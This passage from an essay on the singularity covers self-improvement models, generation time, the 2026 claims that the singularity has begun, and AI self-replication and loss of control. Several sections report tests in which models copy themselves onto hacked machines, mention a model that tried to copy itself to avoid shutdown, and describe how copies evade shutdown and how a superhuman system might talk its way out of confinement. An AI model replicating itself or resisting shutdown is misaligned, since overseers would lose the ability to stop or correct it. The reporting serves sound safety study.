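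Only a narrow range of growth lies between exponential growth and a singularity. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm in a similar formula brings the singularity back. It seems unlikely that real AI research would fall within so narrow a range, but Ord gives a case in which it might. Suppose there are *A* AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of *A* because having more colleagues to learn from makes each slightly more productive. Total progress is then proportional to *A* log *A*.

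Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of a technological singularity, had suggested the same formula in 2003, partly because it avoids infinity. Ord quotes him as finding it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Kurzweil therefore considered a mathematical singularity unlikely.

Ord would consider the *A* log *A* case a minor point if its only support were the form of these equations, because duplicated effort or a shortage of good ideas could easily slow growth further. He thinks growth without a singularity becomes much more likely once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

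### Why the length of each round matters

The equations above treat self-improvement as continuous, so that every gain immediately helps to produce the next, but real feedback comes in rounds. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps of that length, which are too short to matter for most purposes. In AI development, a round may take months or years, because developers have to build and train a new system before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

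Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and each round adds *A*² to it. If *A* instead grows continuously at a rate of *A*² per year, it becomes infinite after one year. With one-year rounds, *A* is only 2 by then, and the next four rounds take it to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. This growth is extremely fast, but it is not a singularity. A formula with faster growth wouldn't produce one either, because only a limited number of one-year rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

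A singularity therefore requires the rounds to get shorter. Ord states the exact condition as a theorem, in which *T*ₙ is the time taken by round *n* and Δ*A*ₙ is the gain from a round:

*A*(*t*) has a singularity if and only if Σ*T*ₙ converges and Σ Δ*A*ₙ diverges to +∞

For an intelligence explosion to lead to a singularity, the lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time, and the gains must add up to infinity. Ord names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner could complete infinitely many steps.

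A singularity requires the lengths of the rounds to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to infinity. If the lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so *A* is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, *A* can never exceed its starting value plus that total. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish within a finite time, and their gains raise *A* past every finite level before that time ends.

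Generation time can approach zero without producing a singularity. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, although slowly. *A* therefore stays finite at every point in time, even if each round multiplies it by 2^*A*. Starting from 1, *A* would become 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after little more than two years it would be a number 620 digits long.

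A process with much smaller gains can reach a singularity if its rounds are only slightly shorter, with round *n* taking 1/*n*^1.01 years and adding just 1/*n* to *A*. The gains keep shrinking but still add up to infinity, while the rounds take just over 100 years in total. Larger gains can't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten so slowly that their total time is infinite.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If *A* squares itself in every one-year round, it doubles more times each round, so its doubling time approaches zero while its generation time stays at a year. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This growth is faster than exponential, but it isn't a sign of an approaching singularity.

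For the same reason, measurements of the loop's strength over a few years can't settle how it will end. Whether or not the loop sustains itself now, its strength might change later. Ord would still count such measurements as evidence, but he recommends that AI companies also report their generation times.

### Solomonoff's machines and a one-month floor

Ray Solomonoff, who had been at the 1956 meeting that launched AI as a field, described a way for the rounds to shorten. In a simplified version of his model that Ord gives, computing speed doubles every two years as long as people do the research. Then AI takes over. Whenever computers become twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them also work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes half as long:

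2 years + 1 year + 6 months + 3 months + … = 4 years

Each step takes twice as long as in the earlier series, so the steps add up to four years instead of two, at the end of which computing speed is infinite.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) takes money into account. In its model, the cost of computing initially halves every four years, and a fixed yearly budget buys artificial researchers, who make the cost fall faster. If one year's budget at the starting price buys enough of them to match the whole community of human computer scientists, the equations reach infinity, the singularity, after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget they reach it after 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21 and a half, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

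Solomonoff didn't expect an infinite number of researchers. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. But he thought the scientific community would very likely grow to at least 100 times its size over those 11 years. To convey this, he asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and the other major advances of the past century arriving in a single year.

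In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, which then produce knowledge faster. He thought this assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it. But his model still led to a singularity even when he weakened the assumption so that computing power rose only with the square of knowledge.

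Both men used continuous equations with no minimum length for each round. Adding a minimum to the simplified version of Solomonoff's model removes the singularity. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but now it takes a month, and so does every doubling after it.

| Doublings | Increase in speed | Time without a floor | Time with a one-month floor |
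|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24 months | 24 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 months | 46.5 months |
| 6 | 64 times | 47.25 months | 47.5 months |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 48 months, less 1.4 days | 51.5 months |
| 17 | 131,072 times | 48 months, less 16 minutes | 58.5 months |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 48 months | Never |

At 48 months, when computer speed in the original model becomes infinite, speed in the version with a floor has doubled six times. By 58.5 months it has doubled 17 times, so computers are 131,072 times as fast as at the start. Growth is then only exponential, but speed doubles every month, so computers become 4,096 times as fast each year.

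Whether growth is heading for a singularity matters less in practice because the two versions are identical for almost four years, and people living through those years would face the same upheaval in both. Ord adds that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the shape of its growth curve didn't change. If AI simply made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

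### Why a real explosion would stop short of infinity

The generation time must have some minimum. Without one, the thirtieth doubling in the simplified model would take about an eighth of a second, and the fiftieth about a tenth of a microsecond. Light would travel only about 34 metres during the fiftieth doubling, so a signal couldn't cross a large data centre, let alone carry experimental results back to researchers.

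In practice, the minimum time for a round of improvement is probably much longer. According to Ord, the loops that could improve AI take anywhere from seconds to decades. An agent can rewrite some of the software around it in seconds, better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would soon run out of improvements unless the slower ones also made progress.

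The ability of AI systems may also have a ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world and couldn't reliably predict chaotic systems. Silicon chips and neural networks each have limits, and suitable training data may run out. More energy and material would help, but our solar system has only one star, and expansion to others would be slow. An explosion could stop well before any of these limits if AI systems became too complicated to improve.

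Ord thinks it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. AI progress would be roughly exponential at first, because people do the research. It would then accelerate as AI takes over the research and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds can't get much shorter, growth would settle into a new, much faster exponential trend and eventually level off. This sequence assumes that each round yields roughly the same percentage gain. If good ideas become scarce sooner, growth would slow earlier.

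Companies don't publish their generation times, but the intervals between new models give a rough idea. In figures that Shivam takes from Forbes, Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's next frontier model came 186 days later and the one after that 73 days later, while the average gap in 2026 was about 60 days. The early gaps shrank faster than in the simplified model, but the more recent ones shrank much less, as expected near a floor. A handful of releases is limited evidence for this pattern. Companies also work on several models at once and choose release dates partly for marketing reasons, so the real loop may be much longer than the gap between releases.

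Some measures of AI could become infinite without the AI becoming infinitely intelligent. Suppose a system makes a mistake every ten hours on average, then every hundred, and then stops making mistakes altogether. The average time between its mistakes is now infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100%. METR's "time horizon" could also become infinite. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI agent can complete at least half the time. Shivam reports that it rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours in early 2026. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in METR's test, but the system might still be worse than people at other things.

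### The claims of 2026 that the singularity has begun

Several leading figures in AI said in 2026 that the singularity had arrived or was close. Most didn't explain what they meant. The scientist Gary Marcus complained in July, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, that as far as he knew, none of the executives making the claim had defined the term. They can't have meant that any measure of intelligence had become infinite, but their other remarks give some clues about what they did mean.

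Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, chose the most cautious wording. "We're at the foothills of the singularity," he said at the end of Google's developer conference in May, implying that the singularity is still ahead. Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, reports that Hassabis chose the phrase deliberately after debating it with colleagues. He also told Axios that general AI could arrive in four years or even sooner (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

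His meaning is probably closest to Vinge's. La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* reports that, in another interview at the conference, he said general AI would change civilisation so much that nobody could predict with certainty what would follow. He expected rapid but gradual improvement, with no single day when superintelligence arrives, whereas Vinge imagined a sudden event that might surprise even the researchers involved.

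Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July. He posted this three days before the podcast in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made his claim, though some reports describe Musk as agreeing with Altman. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. Those examples would fit both Vinge's idea of machines surpassing people, at least in some fields, and the looser idea that technology is advancing very fast. Musk's post is too short to make clear which he meant. Marcus notes that Musk had already made the same claim in January, before most of these events.

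Altman said on the podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interprets this as a claim that AI can now improve itself, but none of the remarks it quotes are about self-improvement. Altman said that he had waited for this moment all his life and that it would be "hugely positive". A Chinese report, 新智元's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* (2026), includes more of the conversation, in which Altman said that everything is growing exponentially and that no single moment feels like the tipping point.

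This is close to Kurzweil's accelerating change. An exponential curve has no point where a singularity begins, so Altman can say that he is "in" one without identifying a threshold that AI has crossed. He is very unlikely to mean Vinge's limit to prediction, since he confidently predicts a good outcome. In a 2025 essay that Shivam quotes, he called the AI of the time a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code without help.

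Some of Altman's critics used recursive self-improvement as the test instead. When asked whether the singularity had arrived, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered, "No, and nor does Altman", according to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026). He reasoned that Altman expected AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Two South African experts interviewed by TechCentral used the same test, but one thought AI had passed it and the other didn't. Recursive self-improvement is a good test of whether an intelligence explosion could be under way. It doesn't settle whether technology is changing too fast for people to understand, since that could happen while human researchers were still in charge.

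Nick Bostrom suggests that it may be impossible to know when we enter the singularity. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares it to falling into a black hole, where everything still seems normal as the traveller passes the point of no return. If he is right, ordinary life in 2026 isn't evidence against the claim that we have already entered the singularity. But Musk and Altman couldn't tell either, so the comparison doesn't support their confidence that we have.

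In an October lecture to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, Jack Clark of Anthropic defined the singularity as a future in which AI makes science and technology advance so fast that people struggle to keep up (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). He told them "the singularity is here," citing AI's solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, its design of viruses and potential drugs, and its growing ability to operate laboratory equipment.

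Although Clark quoted Vinge, his own definition is closer to Ulam's account of the conversation with von Neumann, because it concerns the pace of technology as a whole. Clark's examples show that AI can now make important discoveries, but they don't measure how much faster science is moving, and he presented the general acceleration as expected over the coming years. He also spent much of the lecture on how countries could prepare for the change and share its benefits. This advice would be of little use if the future had already become as unpredictable as Vinge expected.

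## What self-replication adds to self-improvement

In Techopedia's definition, the "self-replicating aspects" of AI take over decisions from people. This gives copying a larger role than most writers on the intelligence explosion give it. An AI can copy itself without improving itself, and vice versa.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of AI, describes a self-replicating agent as one that installs a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the agent's code, the software it needs to run, and its weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The replica doesn't have to be better than the original, whereas a system produced by self-improvement does, though it need not resemble the system that designed it.

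A computer worm can copy itself for years without getting better at anything. Conversely, AI models can contribute to self-improvement without copying themselves. Chan and colleagues report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This work helps produce new models with new weights.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machines

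John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-reproduction in the late 1940s, starting from an apparent conflict between organisms and machines. Living things reproduce, and over the course of evolution simple organisms have had far more complicated descendants. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another machine seems to need a full description of it as well as assembly instructions, so each generation of machines ought to be simpler than the last.

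Von Neumann's answer was a machine with a constructor, a copier, a control unit and a coded description of all this machinery. It reproduces in three steps:

1. The constructor follows the description and builds a new machine from loose parts.
2. The copier duplicates the description without interpreting it.
3. The control unit puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

The second step prevents an infinite regress. If the description had to contain a description of itself, that one would have to contain another, without end. The description therefore covers only the machinery, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions and as something to copy.

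Von Neumann considered mere self-replication trivial, according to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, because crystals achieve it without becoming more complex. He wanted to know how a machine could have descendants more capable than itself. In his design, a change to a machine's description alters the next machine, and the copier passes the change on to every later generation. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, says he showed how offspring could perform more complex tasks than their parents.

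Von Neumann thought there was a critical level of complexity, probably millions of simple parts. Machines below that level could build only simpler machines, but above it, he said, the process could become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex than itself. His idea resembles Good's, but he was explaining how complexity could grow at all and didn't argue that it would grow quickly. In living things, that growth has taken billions of years.

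The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch came closer in 1952, six years before Good's lecture at IBM. Describing von Neumann's proposal, he imagined a machine that gathers parts from its surroundings and builds another like itself, with its own assembler and program. Since the machine could also learn, he thought it could make others "better adapted to its environment or changing as the environment changed".

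McCulloch's machine copies itself and improves, and because it learns, its improvements don't depend on lucky accidents. But it lacks Good's feedback loop. A machine that is better adapted to its environment isn't necessarily better at designing machines, so each generation might take as long to improve on its predecessor as the previous one did.

AI models are much easier to copy than von Neumann's machines would have been. A model's weights are a file, which any computer with enough storage can duplicate. Finding a computer powerful enough to run the model is harder. The copies are also exact, so natural selection has no differences to act on, and no copy will become better than the original unless a person or an AI system changes it.

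### Copies as workers

In current arguments for an intelligence explosion, copying matters mainly as a source of labour. Educating one human AI researcher takes decades. Training an AI model is expensive, but its developer can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues write that thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson suggests that the top researchers behind today's biggest innovations might number only in the "double digits".

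The AI workforce could then grow further as software improved. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives an example that starts with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. Software then improves as much as if computing power had grown a million times, a gain that would take about six years at the recent pace. The company could now run 30 million AI researchers, each far more capable than before and thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Counting only thinking time, the workforce would have grown from the equivalent of 900,000 people to 3.6 billion.

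These numbers are only illustrative. The available computing power limits how many copies a company can run. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but every running copy occupies chips. Without better software, a company needs 1,000 times as many chips to run 1,000 times as many copies.

AI researchers also have to share those chips with experiments and paying customers. Ten of the 25 researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed raised the trade-off between using computing power for research and selling access to models. One thought that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that rate, a company might prefer to keep its best models for its own research.

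Even with enough chips, output would not rise in proportion to the number of researchers, because some would duplicate each other's work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses this limit. Copies of one model may be especially prone to duplication because their training is identical. A company can reduce the problem by giving them different tasks, but only if it can divide the research into enough useful pieces.

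Suppose research output rises with the square root of the number of researchers, which is a λ of 0.5 in Jones's model. A company that goes from 3,000 researchers to 3 million would then produce only about 32 times the output with 1,000 times the researchers. Even so, research that used to take a year would take less than 12 days. If λ were 0.2, output would rise only fourfold, and the same research would take three months.

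A company in the square-root case might do better with fewer copies. If it switched off half of them, it would lose only 29% of their output and could use the freed chips for experiments.

AI might also find better ways to divide up research and combine the results. Epoch AI's article considers what would happen if the number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel rose over time. If that number rose at least as fast as the AI workforce, the limit wouldn't prevent an explosion. If it rose more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion would still occur, but less quickly. An even slower rise might sustain only ordinary exponential growth.

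### Copies that nobody authorised

Copying also makes a system harder to switch off. A company can normally stop a program by shutting down the computers it runs on. If the program has put working copies on computers elsewhere, people have to find and stop those copies too, before they make more.

Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes a warning from Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety group Palisade Research. He thinks the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

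To survive for long, such a system would need to acquire resources and adapt to new challenges as well as copy itself. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call this combination of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". Without resources, the system would have nothing to run its copies on, and if it couldn't adapt, it might fail as soon as people improved their defences.

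An AI system could copy itself without any desire to survive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes tests in which an agent has to balance the workload of an AI service, or operate while an automated process shuts services down to free up resources. An agent in either situation might start more copies of itself because the copies help it do its job.

### What replication tests have found

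The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, developed RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that measure skills a self-replicating system would need, such as obtaining computing power and keeping access to it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

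AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The tests also used simplified versions of the steps. AISI adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a model with a perfect score might be unable to replicate itself, and might never try.

AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Futurism mentions an older version of ChatGPT that tried to copy itself to another drive when it learned it would be shut down, but this also happened in a simulated environment.

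*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a study from Fudan University in China, tested whether 32 AI systems could complete the whole process, with ten attempts each. Eleven of the systems succeeded, including some built on models with only 14 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The researchers had told the systems to replicate, so the experiment did not test whether they would do so without being told.

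These results look more alarming than AISI's, but the tests probably differ in how much of the replication process they include. RepliBench has tasks such as passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. A system that starts with the necessary files and a suitable machine can skip those tasks.

In 2026, Palisade Research made the task harder by having AI models break into other, deliberately vulnerable computers. Min (2026) reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that one of Alibaba's Qwen models produced working copies of itself in 33% of attempts, and a larger one did so in 19%. In one run, the smaller model spread through a chain of computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt.

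Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 81%, but it was copying Qwen rather than itself. The researchers asked Claude and GPT models to install Qwen because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release their models' weights. The 81% measures how well Claude could spread a model whose files it already had. To replicate itself, Claude would first have to obtain its own weights from Anthropic.

Even so, success rates have risen quickly. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one expert points out that Anthropic's best models went from 6% to 81% within 12 months, and OpenAI's from zero to 33%.

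Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert not involved in the study, compared its test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results would look much less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring. He added that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would attract attention.

Smaller models avoid much of that second problem. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with models that might spread across cheap household devices connected to the internet. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, though The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that these tests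 left out some security steps.

Zhou and Freeman estimated in October that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. A self-replicating model of this kind would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. It might spread slowly, however, with the number of copies taking days to double. If the number doubled every three days, one copy would become a million in about two months, provided the model could find that many suitable devices.

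A million such copies could be a serious security problem without contributing much to an intelligence explosion. A model small enough for a household device is much weaker than the leading models. Training a better one usually takes many powerful chips with fast connections between them, and the scattered devices where unauthorised copies could hide most easily are a poor substitute.

A leading model that escaped into a large data centre would be more dangerous in this respect, because it would have the computing power to work on a successor. But the data centre's operators would be more likely to notice it, since it would be using expensive chips they wanted for something else.

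### The Beijing statement

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve the step and help with it. The limit covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Scientists proposed it at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

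It makes sense to put copying and improving under one rule if the concern is that AI systems could create other powerful systems that nobody approved. It then matters little whether the new system is identical to the old one or better.

The rule prohibits the ability to replicate without approval, so a system could break it before ever trying to replicate. The models that completed the whole process in tests arguably have that ability already, at least under easy conditions. The rule also requires human assistance, so a project in which AI designed its successor with no human help would seem to break it even if a company's managers had approved the project.

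The statement is a proposal by scientists and doesn't bind governments or companies. Its signatories wanted governments to register powerful models, and developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, senior Chinese officials who met the scientists on the second day were enthusiastic about it.

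### Whether an intelligence explosion needs replication

An intelligence explosion doesn't require AI systems to copy themselves without permission. At the imagined company that made five years of progress in six months, the managers could have decided how many copies to run and where to run them. Unauthorised copies would not have made the research faster unless they ran on additional computing power.

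Authorised copies are much more important, though still not strictly necessary. A single AI system could design a better successor, hand over its work and shut down, and the successor could do the same. But one system would have to think extraordinarily fast to match thousands of human researchers, so an intelligence explosion in the near future would probably depend on running many copies at once.

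Replication isn't sufficient either. In the square-root example, the jump to 3 million researchers makes progress 32 times as fast, but that speedup happens only once. The gains compound only if the copies also self-improve, by discovering ways to build better AI or to run more of it on the same chips.

Copying by itself does not transfer decisions to machines. A worm on a million computers can do enormous damage without deciding anything on anyone's behalf. Replication matters most when people want to take a decision back from a machine, because a system with copies in many places is harder to overrule.

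## How decisions could pass from people to machines

Techopedia's definition ends with AI taking over decisions from people, but superior intelligence doesn't by itself put a machine in charge. The strongest chess program only chooses chess moves, and an adviser far cleverer than the president still can't sign a law. To take over decisions, machines need the authority to make them or some other means of controlling the outcome. For this to harm people, the machines (or whoever directs them) must also have aims that differ from most people's, and the people overseeing them must fail to notice or stop them.

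Handing over a decision is also different from losing control of it, which begins when people can no longer take the decision back. A pension fund that lets software choose its shares, for example, can go back to human managers next month.

### Turing's expectation and Vinge's prisoner

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave in Manchester in about 1951, Alan Turing said that once machines had started to think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said. He mentioned Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which people have destroyed their machines for fear the machines would supplant them.

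Turing concluded that machines that think better than people would come to rule, but he didn't say who would put them in charge or how they would take control themselves. In a BBC talk in 1951, he considered keeping them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought people would still feel humbled. Good later hoped that such a machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it.

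In a 1993 essay, Vinge said he thought people could not confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Three years of a prisoner's thinking would take about a minute and a half of the masters' time. Vinge also doubted that built-in rules would help, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

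The prisoner in this story wants to get out, and the masters act on advice they haven't had time to check. Someone outside still has to unlock the door, however fast the prisoner thinks. Masters who tested every suggestion at their own pace would be much safer, but they would lose most of the benefit of such a fast thinker, and a competitor who skipped the tests would get ahead of them.

### What has to be added to intelligence

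Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out the missing parts in more detail. They argue that an AI system could cause a catastrophe without being conscious or hostile. What matters for a system acting on its own is a combination of five properties:

- capability, or skill at the relevant tasks;
- autonomy, meaning how far it can choose and carry out steps without approval;
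- access to tools, accounts or people who act on what it produces;
- persistence, which lets it build on earlier steps over time; and
- strategic competence, the ability to anticipate opponents and adapt to them.

They add two factors that aren't abilities of the system: how far its behaviour departs from what its developers intended, and how weak the safeguards around it are. The danger then depends on all seven:

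ρ = *f*(*C*, *A*, *X*, *P*, *S*, *M*, *W*)

The letters *C* to *S* stand for the five properties in order, *M* for the departure from the developers' intentions and *W* for the weakness of the safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify the function or give a scale for its parts, so nobody can calculate a probability from it. It is shorthand for what anyone making an argument about such a system has to explain.

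A system needs access as well as intelligence to act. If it can read a company's database but not write to it, it can't alter the records directly, however intelligent it is. It might still persuade an employee to alter them.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a different sequence for disempowerment, in which people transfer authority to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose every realistic way of getting it back. Each step needs its own evidence, because people can delegate a decision for decades and still be able to reverse it.

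### Delegation inside AI companies

The transfer could begin with decisions about AI research, if people become the slowest part of that research. Suppose one round of experiments takes nine days of work and one day of human review. Skipping the review would save a tenth of the time, probably too little to tempt many managers. If AI did the work 30 times as fast, the work would take about seven hours, but the review would still take a day. Skipping the review would then make each round more than four times as fast.

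A company that expects its rivals to skip human review will find it hard to keep its own. It might begin by reviewing only unusual results, then let an AI system decide which results are unusual, and eventually read only AI-written summaries. People could step in at any stage, but they would know less and less about what they were approving. Anthropic's AI already does part of the company's research with only high-level supervision.

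Requiring a person's approval may not help much. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of a judge who has to decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues for building an even more capable one.

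People might also be unable to understand the decisions, however much time they had. In the most extreme outcome Conitzer considers, AI comes to think about the world in terms that people can't follow. Asking people for guidance would then be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. A dog can have a useful opinion on whether to eat or go to the park first, but it doesn't know what moving abroad involves. Conitzer doesn't predict that self-improvement will go that far, and he says it might fizzle out.

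Some researchers hope AI will also take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Conitzer welcomes help from AI but sees a contradiction in automating this work completely. Building the AI that does it would be the last alignment work people ever did, so they would have to get it right without knowing what was coming.

The signals that should prompt a company to be more careful can also arrive late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public version of the risk report "overall understates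 the level of acceleration" at the company.

This route begins with managers giving decisions to AI, often for good reasons, so "takes over" describes its start poorly. Most of the decisions are technical, and a company loses little by letting AI choose the settings for an experiment. The serious change comes when AI chooses its successors' aims and designs the tests they must pass, because people then rely on AI to judge whether they can trust AI. This route depends heavily on the speed of research. When research is slow, human review delays it little, but in an explosion a company that kept human review would lose most of its potential progress.

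### Gradual disempowerment

Decisions could also pass to machines throughout society without an intelligence explosion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that small, steady improvements in AI might be enough. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present largely because they can't function without them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

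1. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because the systems depend on their labour and thinking.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for that labour and thinking.
3. Organisations that insist on keeping people in charge lose ground to those that don't.
4. Systems that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to object.
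5. Losses in one area cause losses in others, until people can't meaningfully influence what happens.

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to illustrate how the economy depends on people. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide it because they want the money, and most customers get the money to buy it from working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and by the paper's measure, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% for over a century. If AI did the work instead, most of that pay would stop going to people, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

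In this scenario, competition leads people to hand decisions over to machines. A firm whose AI chooses suppliers and investments within seconds has an advantage over one that waits for a manager's approval. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over. The change would then be harder to reverse, because fewer people would be qualified to take the work back.

Politics could make matters worse. A government funded by taxes on AI profits rather than wages has less need to keep its citizens content. The companies earning those profits could spend some of them on shaping laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

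In the milder outcome, people stay rich through shares or a basic income but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving them struggling to afford necessities in a world that looks wealthy.

The fourth step is probably the easiest to dispute. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have considerable influence in many countries because they vote and own property. People might keep their influence over an automated economy by owning the machines and taxing them. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has seen how well such rights last in a society that doesn't need people. Even the cruellest past systems relied on people, which gave them some influence and limited how long a system could neglect their basic needs.

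*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Progress may be interrupted, because AI companies need customers, investors and permission to build data centres, and mass unemployment or a political revolt could deprive them of all three.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process involving many AI systems, with no single agent and no single defining event behind it. This makes it hard to resist, because people never face one obvious decision that they could refuse. It also makes it easy to leave out of a risk assessment. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid that mistake by dividing the probability of a permanent, existential loss into two parts:

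*p*(permanent loss) = *p*(permanent loss with a catastrophe) + *p*(permanent loss without one)

An assessment that considers only disasters leaves out the second part, which includes a future where people are healthy and prosperous but can never regain control.

Techopedia's phrase describes the result of gradual disempowerment better than the process. Machines would end up making most of the important decisions, even if none of them had tried to. This route depends less on speed than the others do, and it could happen over thirty years of unremarkable progress. Faster progress would still make it more dangerous, because laws and habits would have less time to adapt.

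### A system that seizes control

In the best-known scenario, an AI system takes control against people's wishes. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the standard argument for taking this possibility seriously.

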